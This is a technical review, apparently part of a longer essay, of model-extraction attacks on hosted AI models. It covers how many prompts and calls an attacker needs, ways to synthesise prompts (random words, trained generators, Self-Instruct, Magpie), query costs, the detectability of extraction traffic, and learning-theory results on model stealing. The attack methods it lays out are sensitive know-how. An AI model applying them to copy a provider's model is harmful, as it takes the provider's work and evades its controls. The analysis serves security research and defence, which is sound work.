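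The 16,000-prompt arrangement also had fewer than 16,000 usable prompts. On a problem it solves 10% of the time, the teacher has a 66% chance of failing all four tries, and the problem would then drop out of the training set. With 128 tries, the problem would almost certainly stay in, so the arrangement with few prompts kept a larger share of its hard problems.

The experiment covered one subject and its smallest set had 500 competition problems, so it doesn't show what happens with 50 prompts or with a general assistant. The teacher had only 4 billion parameters and wrote fairly short answers, averaging about 1,300 tokens in the 3,000-problem experiment. Yu and colleagues did not study large frontier teachers, which an attacker would most want to copy.

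### Where more prompts did help

Wu and colleagues ran nearly the same comparison on programming tasks and got the opposite result. With 64,000 solutions in total, training on 64,000 tasks with one solution each worked better than training on 16,000 tasks with four each, which worked better than 8,000 with eight. The advantage remained at 200,000 solutions, where a student trained on 200,000 tasks with one solution each solved 60.3% of LiveCodeBench, and one trained on 25,000 tasks with eight each solved 52.5%.

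The student with fewer tasks fell furthest behind on the easy problems, scoring 82.0% against the other student's 96.8%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to gaps in its coverage of common types of problem. Competition programming uses many separate algorithms, and eight solutions to a sorting task won't teach a student about shortest paths. Their student gained more from training, rising from 17.5% to 60.3%, while none of the maths students gained more than about 25 points. It may have had more new material to learn, which would make a wide range of tasks more valuable. The teachers were also much larger and wrote longer answers, so the subject may not fully explain the difference.

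Guha and colleagues' results are closer to those of Yu and colleagues. They kept the total at 31,600 examples and collected one, four or 16 answers per question from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. With science questions, after they removed exact duplicates, student models averaged 35.0%, 35.8% and 36.2% across maths, code and science tests. The differences are small, with standard errors of 0.4 to 0.5 points, but they don't show a penalty for using about 2,000 questions instead of 31,600. In maths, four answers per question worked best and 16 came second. Guha and colleagues chose 16 for their final dataset because it allowed a larger set.

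Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, tried to put a number on each choice. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on seven collections of DeepSeek-R1's answers to maths and programming prompts, from 36,000 to 2.2 million answers, and fitted

accuracy = a × log₂(prompts) + b × log₂(answers per prompt) + c.

With prompts and calls on a common scale, the fit gave a = 4.831 and b = 2.635. This suggests that prompts matter more, but seven collections are very few for estimating three numbers, and several of them increased both prompts and calls at once. Because the scale is in standard deviations, the coefficients don't show how much an attacker gains by doubling its prompts or its calls.

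Their last two collections are more useful for judging a data-limited attacker, because they had similar numbers of prompts but the larger had nearly twice as many answers per prompt. The extra answers raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME, an American maths competition, from 41.3% to 49.3%. Extra answers can therefore help even if extra prompts would have helped more. Liu, Yang and colleagues recommend collecting more answers once new prompts become hard to find, as they are for a data-limited attacker.

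Two further results seem to favour more prompts over more answers per prompt, but in both, something else changed too. *QED-Nano* (2026) trained a small model to write mathematical proofs and got better results from 4,300 examples, one per problem, than from the full set of 7,500. The smaller set contained only correct solutions, so the improvement may have come from removing mistakes. In *NaturalThoughts* (2025), student models kept improving as the number of questions rose from 1,000 to 10,000 to 100,000, but the number of answers rose as well.

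These experiments suggest that an attacker with a few hundred good prompts can teach a student model a style of reasoning in a subject its earlier training covered. The attacker will probably need many more prompts to teach it new material.

### How different are the extra answers?

A second answer is most useful if it solves the problem in a different way, but often it doesn't. In *Reasoning Path Divergence*, Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025) examined 1,600 maths problems, each with at least ten sampled solutions. For 58% of the problems, a language model judged that all the solutions followed essentially the same strategy.

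They developed a way to find the exceptions. A language model summarises each solution as a list of steps, and a second model turns each step into a vector. If the shorter solution has steps a₁ to a_m and the longer one has steps b_j, the distance between them is

(1/m) × Σ_i min_j [1 − cos(a_i, b_j)].

This measure compares each step in the shorter solution with its closest match in the longer one. Two solutions that differ only in wording get a low score. Pairs chosen by this measure used different strategies 53% of the time, versus 27% for random pairs.

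Ju and colleagues then trained one student on 100 problems with three varied solutions each, and another on 300 problems with one solution each. The two were about equally accurate with one try at each test problem. With 16 tries, the student trained on varied solutions was 2.8% more likely to get at least one right. An attacker using this method would need to collect more than 300 solutions, because the researchers selected their 300 examples from a pool of at least 16,000.

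An attacker can also get variety by sending its prompts to several models. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compared students trained on twelve solutions per prompt from one teacher with students trained on one solution from each of twelve teachers. All the students were then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Those with twelve teachers did better on puzzles and maths. Choosing solutions that took different routes helped even when they all came from one teacher. An attacker who only wants a capable student could use twelve providers, each with its own cap on calls, but the result would not be a close copy of any one model.

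Training on several solutions to the same problem may also help a student with problems that are especially hard for it. In *CoScale-RL* (2026), researchers collected ten correct solutions to each of 90 probability and counting problems, and trained separate students on between one and ten solutions per problem. Some problems were solved only by students trained on several solutions. The researchers tested the students on the same 90 problems, so the results don't show that the extra solutions helped with new ones.

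Before paying for more answers, an attacker can train for longer on those it has, which requires no calls. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, for a fixed number of training updates, student models did better with fewer examples repeated more often. Liu, Yang and colleagues found that their students levelled off after five or six passes through the data. Students with more answers per prompt levelled off at a higher accuracy, so the additional answers produced a gain that further repetition did not.

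### Estimating what the teacher usually answers

Someone who wants a faithful copy may care how often the teacher gives each reply, for example how often it recommends one treatment over another. If it gives a particular reply with probability q, the share of that reply in n independent calls has a standard error of

√(q(1 − q) / n).

For q = 0.6, ten calls give an error of about 15 percentage points, and 100 calls give one of about five. Halving the error takes four times as many calls. Counting identical answers works for short replies or final results, but a long answer almost never recurs word for word, so the attacker has to group long answers by meaning first.

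Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, used repeated calls in this way for a legitimate purpose, to build a small model that could indicate when a hosted model's answer was unreliable. They sent each prompt several times, kept the answers that agreed most in meaning, and trained the small model until a second model could no longer reliably distinguish its answers from the originals. The small model therefore learns the hosted model's typical answers but not its rarer ones.

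Rejection sampling also distorts the distribution of the teacher's answers. If the teacher gets a problem wrong 40% of the time, a student trained on all of its answers will tend to learn that error rate, while a student trained only on the correct ones will not. Filtering may therefore make the student better at solving problems but less like the teacher.

### What more calls can't supply

Repeated calls reveal the teacher's behaviour only on the prompts the attacker has. An attacker that sends 500 maths problems 128 times each will learn nothing about how the teacher drafts a contract or refuses a dangerous request. The limitation was milder with Wang and colleagues' school-level problems, but extra feedback on them still didn't make up for the lack of harder ones.

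Even within one task, a student can overfit to the wording of its training prompts. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) describes experiments with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid. The prompt states which words mean up, down, left and right. A student that always sees the same words can memorise them and ignore the instructions. Students trained with varied words did much better with instructions they had not seen before. More answers to a fixed prompt would not have produced this improvement, so the attacker needs new prompts, which it may be able to generate from those it has.

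More calls also can't provide a reliable check on the answers. The usual substitute is a majority vote, in which the attacker accepts the most common answer. This works well when wrong answers vary, but it fails when the teacher keeps making the same mistake. In the earlier example, the teacher's accuracy is 95% on half of the prompts and 25% on the other half. If all wrong tries at a hard prompt give the same answer, a vote over nine tries is right on nearly all of the easy prompts but only 5% of the hard ones. Its overall accuracy is about 52%, worse than the 60% from asking once.

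Wu and colleagues used voting to decide what a correct program should output. On existing problems with known answers, a vote among eight solutions was right 94.7% of the time. People checked 150 of the machine-written tasks and found that the voted outputs were right for 87.3% of them. Wu and colleagues warn that voting can miss errors that the teacher models share.

An essay or a piece of advice may have no final answer to count. An attacker can still choose the reply most similar to the others, as Cui and colleagues did, but the teacher's most typical reply may not be its best.

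## Can an attacker make the prompts it lacks?

A data-limited attacker has calls to spare but too few suitable prompts. If it could easily make more, only the query budget would limit it. Libon and colleagues assume that it can't. They kept D fixed in their experiments and note that varying it would have required another dataset or a way to synthesise more problems like the ones they had. Other researchers have been synthesising inputs since at least 2019, at first to copy classifiers and later to train chat models without paying people to write examples. Making these inputs takes anywhere from no calls to several million.

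### Random words

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, copied four text services without any real examples of the tasks. Each service was BERT, a publicly released language model, trained further for one task, such as judging whether a film review is positive. The researchers sent each service either strings of random words or passages from Wikipedia, and trained their own copy of BERT on the replies. Some tasks needed inputs with a little structure. To make a question about a passage, they drew random words from it, put a question word in front and added a question mark.

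Using 67,349 random-word queries, which cost about $62, the researchers copied a sentiment classifier. The copy was right 90.1% of the time, compared with 93.1% for the original. Copying worked less well on harder tasks. On MNLI, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, 392,702 random-word queries produced a copy with 76.3% accuracy, against 85.8% for the original. On a yes-or-no reading task, the researchers left out random words because training on them had failed. A copy made with Wikipedia passages reached 72.7%, against 76.1% for the original, but only with 50 times as many queries as the original had training examples.

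These experiments also show roughly how many invented inputs it takes to match real ones. On SQuAD, a set of questions about passages of text, a model trained on a tenth of the real examples (about 8,800) scored 84.1 out of 100. Copies trained on random words needed about 438,000 queries, 50 times as many, to score 84.8. On MNLI, no number of invented queries matched the 81.9% that a tenth of the real examples gave. Even 3.9 million Wikipedia queries gave only 79.3%.

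Random words worked fairly well partly because the attacker started with BERT, which was already trained on general text, and only had to train it on the task. They worked less well than real questions because many of the replies were close to arbitrary. Krishna and colleagues trained five versions of the SQuAD service that differed only in their random starting point. The versions' agreement was 96.9 out of 100 on real training questions, but only 53.0 on Wikipedia queries and 41.2 on random words. Where the versions disagree, a reply depends more on the random starting point than on the task. Queries on which the versions agreed produced better copies, but an attacker with access to only one version can't tell which queries those are.

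### A generator that looks for disagreement

An attempt to copy an image classifier can fail badly if the attacker queries it with the wrong pictures. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier that was right 95.5% of the time. Querying it with CIFAR-100, a closely related image collection, produced a copy with 93.5% accuracy. Photographs of house numbers gave at most 66.6%, and handwritten digits 37.2%.

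They then tried to do without real pictures, a setting that *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) calls the most challenging for an attacker. They trained a second network, the generator G, to turn random noise z into a picture. The victim V and the student S both classify the picture, and a loss L measures how far apart their outputs are. Training aims for

min_S max_G E_z [L(V(G(z)), S(G(z)))].

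Training adjusts the student to reduce its disagreement with the victim and the generator to increase it, so the generator keeps producing pictures that the student has not yet learned to classify as the victim does. This method creates new inputs, whereas the disagreement rules described earlier rank prompts the attacker already has.

To improve the generator, the attacker has to know how the disagreement would change if the picture changed slightly. It can't look inside the victim, so it sends the picture, then sends copies altered slightly in m random directions, and compares the replies. This takes m + 1 queries for every picture used to train the generator. If each cycle has n_G generator steps and n_S student steps, the share of queries that directly train the student is

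r = n_S / (n_S + (m + 1) × n_G).

Truong and colleagues used n_G = 1 and n_S = 5. With m = 1, five of every seven queries (71%) train the student. With m = 10, only 31% do. The better estimates at m = 10 didn't make up for the smaller share, as reaching 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 took about 20 million queries, compared with about 10 million at m = 1.

The full attack needed two million queries to copy a house-number classifier with 95.2% accuracy, against the original's 96.2%. On CIFAR-10, the copy reached 88.1% with 20 million queries and 89.9% with 30 million. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so 20 million queries is 400 per training picture. That total excludes any queries used to find good settings for the attack, and the results appeared to be sensitive to those settings.

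Later researchers tried to reduce this number. *CaBaGe* (2024) describes methods that reuse old queries or select among the generated pictures before sending them. Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025), in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, describe a longer-lasting problem. The student's accuracy goes up and down during the attack as the generator's pictures change, and an attacker with no real data can't tell which version of the student to keep. Their method made the accuracy steadier, but they tested it only on small, standard image collections.

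The technique doesn't transfer directly to text, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pictures can. Krishna and colleagues tried a comparable search with text and had little success. The idea of looking for weak spots did carry over. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes Lion, a 2023 method that uses a feedback loop to generate hard instructions for the student, and reports that it used 70,000 queries. That is less than 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 query budget, partly because Lion's student was already a language model.

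### Growing prompts from a few seeds

Once language models could write passable instructions, researchers could ask them for prompts. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) began *Self-Instruct* with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. At each step they showed GPT-3 eight instructions, six written by people and two from earlier steps, and had it write more. They kept a new instruction only if its wording differed enough from every instruction already in the pool. They ended up with 52,445 instructions, about 300 for each original task.

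They trained GPT-3 on its own output to improve it, and its score on 119 unfamiliar tasks rose from 6.8 to 39.9. An OpenAI model trained with private user data and human annotations scored 40.8. One of the researchers then checked 200 of the generated examples. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of them, but the answer was acceptable in only 58%. The unreliable answers matter little to an attacker, because it needs only the prompts from the generator and can get the answers from a stronger teacher.

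Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023) came close to being such an attack, though the Stanford team presented it as open research. Starting from the same 175 seeds, the team used text-davinci-003, a hosted OpenAI model, to produce 52,000 instructions with answers, then trained Meta's LLaMA models on them. They paid OpenAI less than $500, or about a cent per example. According to the project's code page, tatsu-lab's *stanford alpaca*, the price was low partly because they generated 20 instructions at once. At that rate, 52,000 instructions take at least 2,600 calls, plus more to replace those that a filter discards.

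The attacker can also run the generator on its own hardware, which uses no calls. *REFINE-AF* (2025) used the 175 seeds with open models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, though it took about 20 days to produce 15,000 instructions. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023) trained a model to write the instruction that a given piece of text from a web page would answer, then used the text as the answer. An attacker could instead send the instructions to the teacher, and its prompts would be as varied as the web pages they came from.

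### Prompts from an almost empty input

A chat model reads a conversation as one continuous text, with special markers showing where each turn begins. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's Llama 3 chat models only the marker that opens the user's turn. Because a language model continues whatever text it receives, the models wrote requests of the kind a user might make. By repeating this, the researchers collected four million requests without any example requests to start from. The method needs an open-weight model, because whoever runs such a model controls the whole text it reads.

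Generating the prompts was cheap. On four graphics processors, the 8-billion-parameter Llama wrote three million requests in 1.55 hours. At that rate, the 15,000 instructions in *REFINE-AF* would have taken half a minute. Writing the answers took another 50 hours. Xu and colleagues put the total cost at 12 cents per thousand examples. If that cost is divided in proportion to time, 50,000 prompts without answers cost about 18 cents. Sending that many prompts to GPT-6 Astra would cost about $100.

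The prompts also seem to have been good. Xu and colleagues trained the same base model on various datasets and had a GPT model compare each student's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. After adjustment for answer length, the student trained on 300,000 Magpie examples won 22.0% of its comparisons. A student trained on 100,000 examples that the same Llama model had produced by the Self-Instruct method won 7.2%, and one trained on WildChat, a public collection of 652,000 real conversations with GPT models, won 14.6%. Meta's own chat version of the base model won 22.9%.

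Neither comparison isolates the effect of the prompts. The Self-Instruct set was a third the size of the Magpie set, and the WildChat answers came from GPT models while the Magpie answers came from Llama 3. Sending the WildChat and Magpie prompts to the same teacher model would have been more informative.

### What does a made prompt cost in calls?

| Method | Starting point | Inputs made | Calls spent making them |
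|---|---|---|---|
| Random words (Krishna and colleagues) | A list of words | Up to 3.9 million | None |
| Trained generator (Truong and colleagues) | Random noise | About 14 million | About 6 million |
| Seeds and a hosted model (Stanford CRFM) | 175 tasks | 52,000 | At least 2,600 |
| Seeds and a local model (*REFINE-AF*) | 175 tasks | 15,000 | None |
| Almost empty input (Xu and colleagues) | An open chat model | 4 million | None |

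Suppose a hosted model writes b prompts per call and a share s of them survive filtering. One usable prompt, together with one answer, then costs

1 + 1/(b × s) calls.

If each call writes 20 prompts and half are discarded, a new prompt with one answer takes 1.1 calls, 0.1 to write the prompt and 1 to answer it. The data-limited attacker from the first section, with 5,000 prompts and 50,000 calls, could therefore turn its 45,000 spare calls into about 40,900 new prompts with one answer each. If it wrote the prompts on its own machines, it could use every spare call for an answer and get 45,000.

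The attacker may not have to write any prompts. Liu and colleagues assembled their pool from twelve public collections, including LMSYS-Chat-1M for chatbot conversations and NuminaMath-CoT for maths, and kept only the questions. WildChat and ShareGPT, which has 112,000 conversations, are also free to download. Researchers who attacked services in 2019 didn't have these collections. Their availability is the simplest reason to doubt that an attacker copying a general chat model will run short of prompts.

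### Is real data worth more than clever querying?

Shafran and colleagues argue that the literature exaggerates what attackers can do without real data. In their view, the quality of a copy depends mainly on how much in-distribution data the attacker has, and clever ways of choosing or inventing queries add little.

Shafran and colleagues describe an attacker by the real data it holds, the other data it can draw on and its rule for choosing queries. Earlier studies had varied all of these together, so it was hard to know which one made a copy good. Their baseline attacker holds a random share of the victim's training data and sends only that as queries. They then measured how much other kinds of query improved the copy. The CIFAR-10 results in the first section came from this design. They found the same pattern on MNLI, where the copy scored 77.85% with a tenth of the real data and 81.94%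 with half, compared with 83.64% for the victim.

Suppose, for example, that a classifier separates points above the line y = αx from points below it, and that real inputs always have x between 20 and 80. If the same line continues outside that range, the attacker has to find only one number, α, and queries at any x will help. If the boundary instead follows a different line on each side of the range, each new line adds a slope and an intercept, so there are 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 numbers to find. With two new lines on each side, there are nine. Shafran and colleagues put the minimum number of queries for these three cases at two, six and ten. The classifier treats real inputs the same way in all three, so an attacker who knew the range would still need only two queries, but one who doesn't know it has to find the whole boundary.

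To test this on real classifiers, they modified the victims to answer normally only when confident about an input. Otherwise, a victim gave a plausible but false answer, and it gave similar inputs the same false label so that the false answers were hard to notice. Attackers who relied on borrowed or invented pictures then did much worse.

The modification behind that result also gave honest users more wrong answers. At one of the stricter settings, the victim's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 60.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.6% to 49.6% on MNLI. Shafran and colleagues say they built the modified victim to test their hypothesis and don't propose it as a defence. It shows how well attacks would work if a model's behaviour on strange inputs were unrelated to its behaviour on real ones. In ordinary classifiers the two are related, which is why random words worked at all.

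#### How often does a random input help?

Shafran and colleagues also estimated how often a random input would be useful to an attacker, counting an input as useful if the classifier's confidence in its answer was above 90%. For CIFAR-10, 0.00001% of random inputs were useful, so an attacker would need ten million tries on average to find one useful picture. For MNLI, the share was 0.01%, or an average of 10,000 tries for one useful text.

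These figures apply only after the researchers raised a setting called the temperature from 1 to 2, which made the classifiers less confident. At the original temperature of 1, 59% of random pictures and 45% of random texts passed the same test. The estimate isn't very reliable, because changing this one setting moves it from about one in two to one in ten million. Confidence is also a poor guide to usefulness, because classifiers are often confident about nonsense.

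The low estimate for text is also hard to reconcile with the earlier attack on MNLI. If one random text in 10,000 were useful, the 392,702 random-word queries that Krishna and colleagues sent would have included about 39 useful ones, far too few to train a classifier that is right 76% of the time. The comparison is rough because Krishna and colleagues used real words, while Shafran and colleagues, in other experiments, built their "random" texts letter by letter.

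#### 20 million invented queries or 3,000 real pictures?

The cost comparison is stronger evidence. Shafran and colleagues reckon that a company could have all 60,000 CIFAR-10 pictures labelled for about $2,400, and treat collecting them as practically free. An attack makes financial sense only if it costs less than that. With 20 million synthetic queries, each one must cost less than

$2,400 / 20,000,000 = $0.00012.

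With 3,000 real pictures, 5% of the total, each query can cost up to $2,400 / 3,000 = $0.80 before the queries cost more than labelling the whole collection. The sentiment queries in Krishna and colleagues' attack cost just under a tenth of a cent each. At that price, 20 million queries would cost about $18,500, nearly eight times as much as labelling the whole collection.

However, the two attacks don't produce equally good copies. The synthetic attack's copy reached 88.1% accuracy, while 10% of the real pictures gave only 79.21%, and 5% presumably gave less. A fairer comparison uses half of the real pictures, which gave 92.09%. By the same arithmetic, those 30,000 queries can cost up to 8 cents each, still more than 600 times the limit for the synthetic attack. On CIFAR-10, then, an attacker is much better off with real pictures.

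### Does the argument hold for chat models?

The best reason to think so is that attackers mostly want the abilities that are hard to find prompts for. Plenty of free models can already hold a conversation or summarise an article. A frontier model adds skill at difficult and specialised work, where the choice of prompts matters a great deal, as Wang, Lyu and colleagues' maths experiments showed. An attacker who wants a model that can find faults in the design of clinical trials needs to know what such designs look like and where they go wrong. That is the kind of prior knowledge Shafran and colleagues have in mind, and a generator that lacks it will write superficial questions. Libon and colleagues note that known attackers used carefully designed prompts aimed at specific capabilities, which suggests the attackers thought the effort worthwhile.

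Useful inputs are, however, much easier to find for a chat model than for a classifier of small pictures. In Shafran and colleagues' language experiments, Wikipedia sentences and nonsense made of real words often still helped the attacker even against the modified victim. The researchers attribute this to all text drawing on the same fairly small stock of common words, while pictures can differ in endless ways. The attacker still needs prior knowledge about the victim's data, which a generator starting from random noise lacks. It can now get that knowledge by downloading an open chat model, which has learned from large numbers of user requests and can imitate them.

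Querying a chat model can also save an attacker more money than querying an image classifier. Shafran and colleagues found that copies trained on the victim's labels were no better than copies trained on the correct labels. They concluded that the victim was only a labelling service, competing with human workers who charge a few cents per picture. A chat model's answer to a hard problem, however, may be pages of working that an expert would need hours to write. Even an attacker who has to pay for every prompt gets answers that people would charge far more to write.

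Few studies have directly tested whether an attacker can make the prompts it lacks. Liu and colleagues compared generated prompts with natural ones, but the result was inconclusive because the training settings also differed. The strongest result for generated prompts is in programming, where Wu and colleagues' student model more than tripled its score by training on tasks that a model had written.

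Shafran and colleagues are probably right that any attacker needs to know where the useful inputs are. For general assistance and well-documented subjects such as programming, that knowledge is now easy to get, and an attacker with spare calls but few prompts can make the prompts it lacks in an afternoon. In fields where the hard problems are known mainly to specialists or kept in private files, D still limits the attacker, and Libon and colleagues' assumption holds.

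### What do manufactured prompts lack?

Generated sets tend to be less varied than their size suggests. Xu and colleagues observe that variety falls as a set grows, because new prompts are too similar to the seeds. A student trained on GenQA, one of the synthetic sets they compared, won only 9.1% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, although the set had 6.47 million conversations. A student trained on WildChat, which is a tenth of the size, won more. Filters help only partly. The one in *Self-Instruct* compares wording, so it will let through the same task phrased in two different ways. Generators also produce some kinds of text more readily than others. When Wang, Kordi and colleagues asked GPT-3 for sentences to test for grammatical errors, most were correct, so they had to make it choose the label first and then write a sentence to match. Magpie needs no seeds, but more than half of its prompts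 are requests for information. Once somebody has noticed what is missing, an operator can steer it towards mathematics or another language with a short description of the assistant.

The prompts are often too easy. On a test of school maths problems, the student trained on Magpie's filtered prompts from the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 47.9%, while Meta's own chat model scored 71.7%. Adding 150,000 prompts about maths, code and reasoning raised the student's score to 63.1%. Using the larger Llama instead of the smaller one to write the prompts hardly changed the mix of difficulty, but the smaller Llama rated the difficulty and may not have recognised hard questions. Llama 3 dates from 2024, and stronger generators can write harder tasks, as the programming results show. But Wu and colleagues had to remove many tasks, which suggests that difficult ones are also easier to get wrong, and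 an attacker has to use calls to generate flawed tasks before it can discard them.

Unlike a problem from a textbook or competition, which usually comes with its answer, a generated problem has none, and the model that wrote it may not be able to solve it. In *Self-Instruct*, the instruction, input and answer were all valid in only 54% of the examples checked. The attacker can take a majority vote among the teacher's answers, but the vote can be wrong and requires several calls per problem. Retrying failed prompts also becomes unreliable, because the attacker can't always tell which ones failed. Lacking the right answers matters less in maths, where wrong answers proved nearly as good for training as right ones.

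The attacker also needs real problems to test the finished student on, because a student that does well on invented prompts may do badly on real ones. Nguyen and colleagues' point about image classifiers applies here too. Public benchmarks provide test problems for common subjects, but an attacker copying a specialised model may have none.

Manufactured prompts can also stand out from ordinary traffic when a provider examines many of them together. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) tested MMD, the detector that compares distributions, on windows of 1,500 queries from four families of extraction attack. It flagged every window that contained only extraction queries and 0.3% of the windows of ordinary traffic. The detection rate fell to 59% when extraction queries made up 5% of a window. Prompts built from templates or confined to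 medicine were easier to detect than those derived from Wikipedia, which were closer in meaning to the services' normal inputs. This fits the earlier finding that prompts grown from seeds stood out more than natural ones. None of the four families used chat logs or a generator like Magpie, so it is unclear how easy those prompts would be to detect. A large batch of hard maths problems would probably stand out from general traffic whether people or a model had written them.

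## Can one shortage be traded for the other in theory?

An attacker short of data can make up for it by writing new prompts, which takes calls or computing, while one short of calls can choose carefully from a large pool of data. For very simple models, learning theory quantifies this trade-off between data and calls.

### A cut-off on a line

Suppose a model takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs "no" below a secret cut-off and "yes" above it. Real inputs are spread evenly over that range, so a copy whose cut-off is 0.01 too high gets 1% of them wrong.

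An attacker who gets answers for n random points learns only that the cut-off lies between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes". Each of these two points is on average about 1/n from the cut-off, so the gap between them is about 2/n wide. A guess in the middle of the gap is off by about 1/(2n) on average, because the two distances partly cancel. Twenty random points leave an error of about 2.5%. Reducing the error to half a millionth takes a million points and a million calls.

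Now suppose the attacker has the same million points but chooses which ones to send. It sorts them and sends the middle one. Either answer rules out half of the gaps in which the cut-off could lie, and the attacker repeats the step with the half that remains. A million points leave 1,000,001 gaps, and k answers can distinguish at most 2^k of them, so the attacker needs

log₂(1,000,001) ≈ 19.9,

or 20 calls. It ends up with the same gap, about two millionths wide, as the attacker who made a million calls.

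With 100 points there are 101 gaps, and since log₂(101) ≈ 6.7, the attacker can find the right one in seven calls. It can then work out the answer for every point it has, so further calls add no information. The gap is still about 2% wide. A guess in the middle is off by about 0.5% on average and by up to 1% in a gap of that width.

An attacker that can write its own inputs doesn't need any points. It sends 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the interval. After 20 calls it has narrowed the cut-off to an interval 1/2²⁰ wide, slightly less than a millionth.

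| How the attacker gets inputs | Points held | Calls | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random points | 20 | 20 | 2.5% |
| Random points | 1 million | 1 million | Half a millionth |
| Chooses from a pool | 1 million | 20 | Half a millionth |
| Chooses from a pool | 100 | 7 | 0.5% |
| Writes its own | None | 20 | A quarter of a millionth |

The large pool of unlabelled points saved the attacker almost a million calls. Calls could replace points only when the interface accepted inputs that the attacker had made up, because an attacker confined to 100 points does no better with a million calls than with seven.

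Learning theorists study all three situations. Learning from random examples is the standard setting. Choosing examples from a pool is called active learning, and it inspired many of the practical selection rules described earlier. Writing one's own inputs is called learning with membership queries, which Dana Angluin developed in the 1980s. Her L* algorithm can learn any finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a string and accepts or rejects it. The algorithm queries strings it chooses and corrects its guesses when it receives a counterexample. The trained generators that attack image classifiers also produce their own inputs, though they need millions of calls.

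### When does choosing stop helping?

A cut-off is unusually easy to find because every answer rules out half of the remaining possibilities. Suppose instead that the model answers "yes" only inside a band one thousandth of the line wide. A "no" now rules out only band positions close to the point sent. The attacker may need about 1,000 evenly spaced calls to hit the band, and about 20 more to find its two ends to one part in a million. If the attacker already has one real input from inside the band, it can skip the search and find both ends in about 40 calls, so that one input saves nearly 1,000 calls.

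In the mid-2000s, Sanjoy Dasgupta used examples of this kind to show that active learning sometimes saves almost nothing. Angluin had found a similar limit for attackers who write their own inputs. If a model answers "yes" to one secret string of 40 bits and "no" to the other trillion or so, the attacker can only guess. These results support Shafran and colleagues' argument that an attacker needs to know where the useful inputs are.

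Some types of noise can also remove the saving. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer 10% of the time, independently on each call. The attacker can send each point nine times and take the majority answer, which is wrong only about 0.09% of the time. The 20-step search then takes 180 calls, still far fewer than a million, and every step succeeds in about 98% of searches. But if the model always repeats the same wrong answer to the same input, resampling doesn't help. The attacker has to send neighbouring inputs instead, and an attacker with a small pool may not have any.

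Noise that gets worse near the cut-off does the most damage, and it is also plausible, since models tend to be least reliable on borderline cases. Suppose that at a distance x from the cut-off the model is right with probability 50% + x. After n calls, the share of right answers has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. To tell 50% + x from a coin toss, the attacker needs x to be about two standard errors, which gives

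n ≈ 1/x².

Locating the cut-off to within 1% therefore takes about 10,000 calls, and to within a millionth, about a trillion. Each extra decimal place multiplies the number of calls by 100, whereas without noise it added between three and four calls.

### Why are samples not enough for sequence models?

An attacker who can't choose its inputs has to make more queries when the model is a cut-off, and with some other models it faces a calculation that nobody knows how to finish.

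The standard example is noisy parity. A model reads a string of n bits and counts the 1s in a secret set of positions. It answers 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even, but flips some answers at random. For strings of 100 bits and a flip rate of 10%, a few hundred random examples contain enough information to identify the secret set. But the best known general method takes time that grows roughly as 2^(n/log n), which soon becomes impractical.

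The problem is easy if the attacker can choose the strings. It sends a string with a single 1, and the answer shows whether that position belongs to the secret set. Sending each of the 100 such strings 11 times and taking the majority answer for each recovers the whole set about 97% of the time, using 1,100 calls. The budgets that Libon and colleagues defined would not show this difference in difficulty, because they do not limit the attacker's computing.

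*Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to models that produce sequences. A hidden Markov model has an internal state that changes at random from step to step, and each state has its own probabilities for the next symbol. Such a model can represent noisy parity, with about four states for each position in the string. A fast method for learning every hidden Markov model from samples could therefore solve noisy parity quickly, which most researchers believe is impossible.

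Kakade and colleagues instead let the learner make conditional queries, in which it chooses how a sequence begins and receives a random continuation. This is close to sending a prompt to a language model. The model's behavior can be described by a table with a row for every possible beginning and a column for every possible continuation, where each entry is the probability of that continuation after that beginning. If the model has S hidden states, what comes next depends only on how likely each state is then, so every row is a combination of at most S basic rows, and the table has rank at most S. The table is far too large to write down, but a learner who finds a small set of basic rows, and the rule for combining them after each new symbol, can reproduce the model.

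Kakade and colleagues proved that a learner given exact probabilities by the interface can copy any hidden Markov model in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows as a fixed power of the number of states, the length of the sequence and the accuracy required. If the interface returns only sampled continuations, their guarantee depends on a property they call fidelity, which is so low for some models that the guarantee is useless.

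*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) removed that condition. Its algorithm uses only sampled continuations and works for every model whose table has low rank, including every hidden Markov model with few states. The main difficulty was that small errors multiply as the copy generates a sequence, because it has to re-express its position in terms of new basic rows after every symbol. The algorithm corrects the position at each step by solving an optimisation problem. The finished copy can generate any number of sequences without another call to the original.

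These learners can start with an empty prompt, let the model generate text, and use that text to begin later queries. For models with this structure, an attacker with enough calls doesn't need any data.

### Does the hardness assumption still stand?

The belief that samples alone are not enough depends on the assumption that noisy parity is hard. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) states this as the assumption that no randomised polynomial-time algorithm recovers a random secret with a constant chance of success once the strings are long enough.

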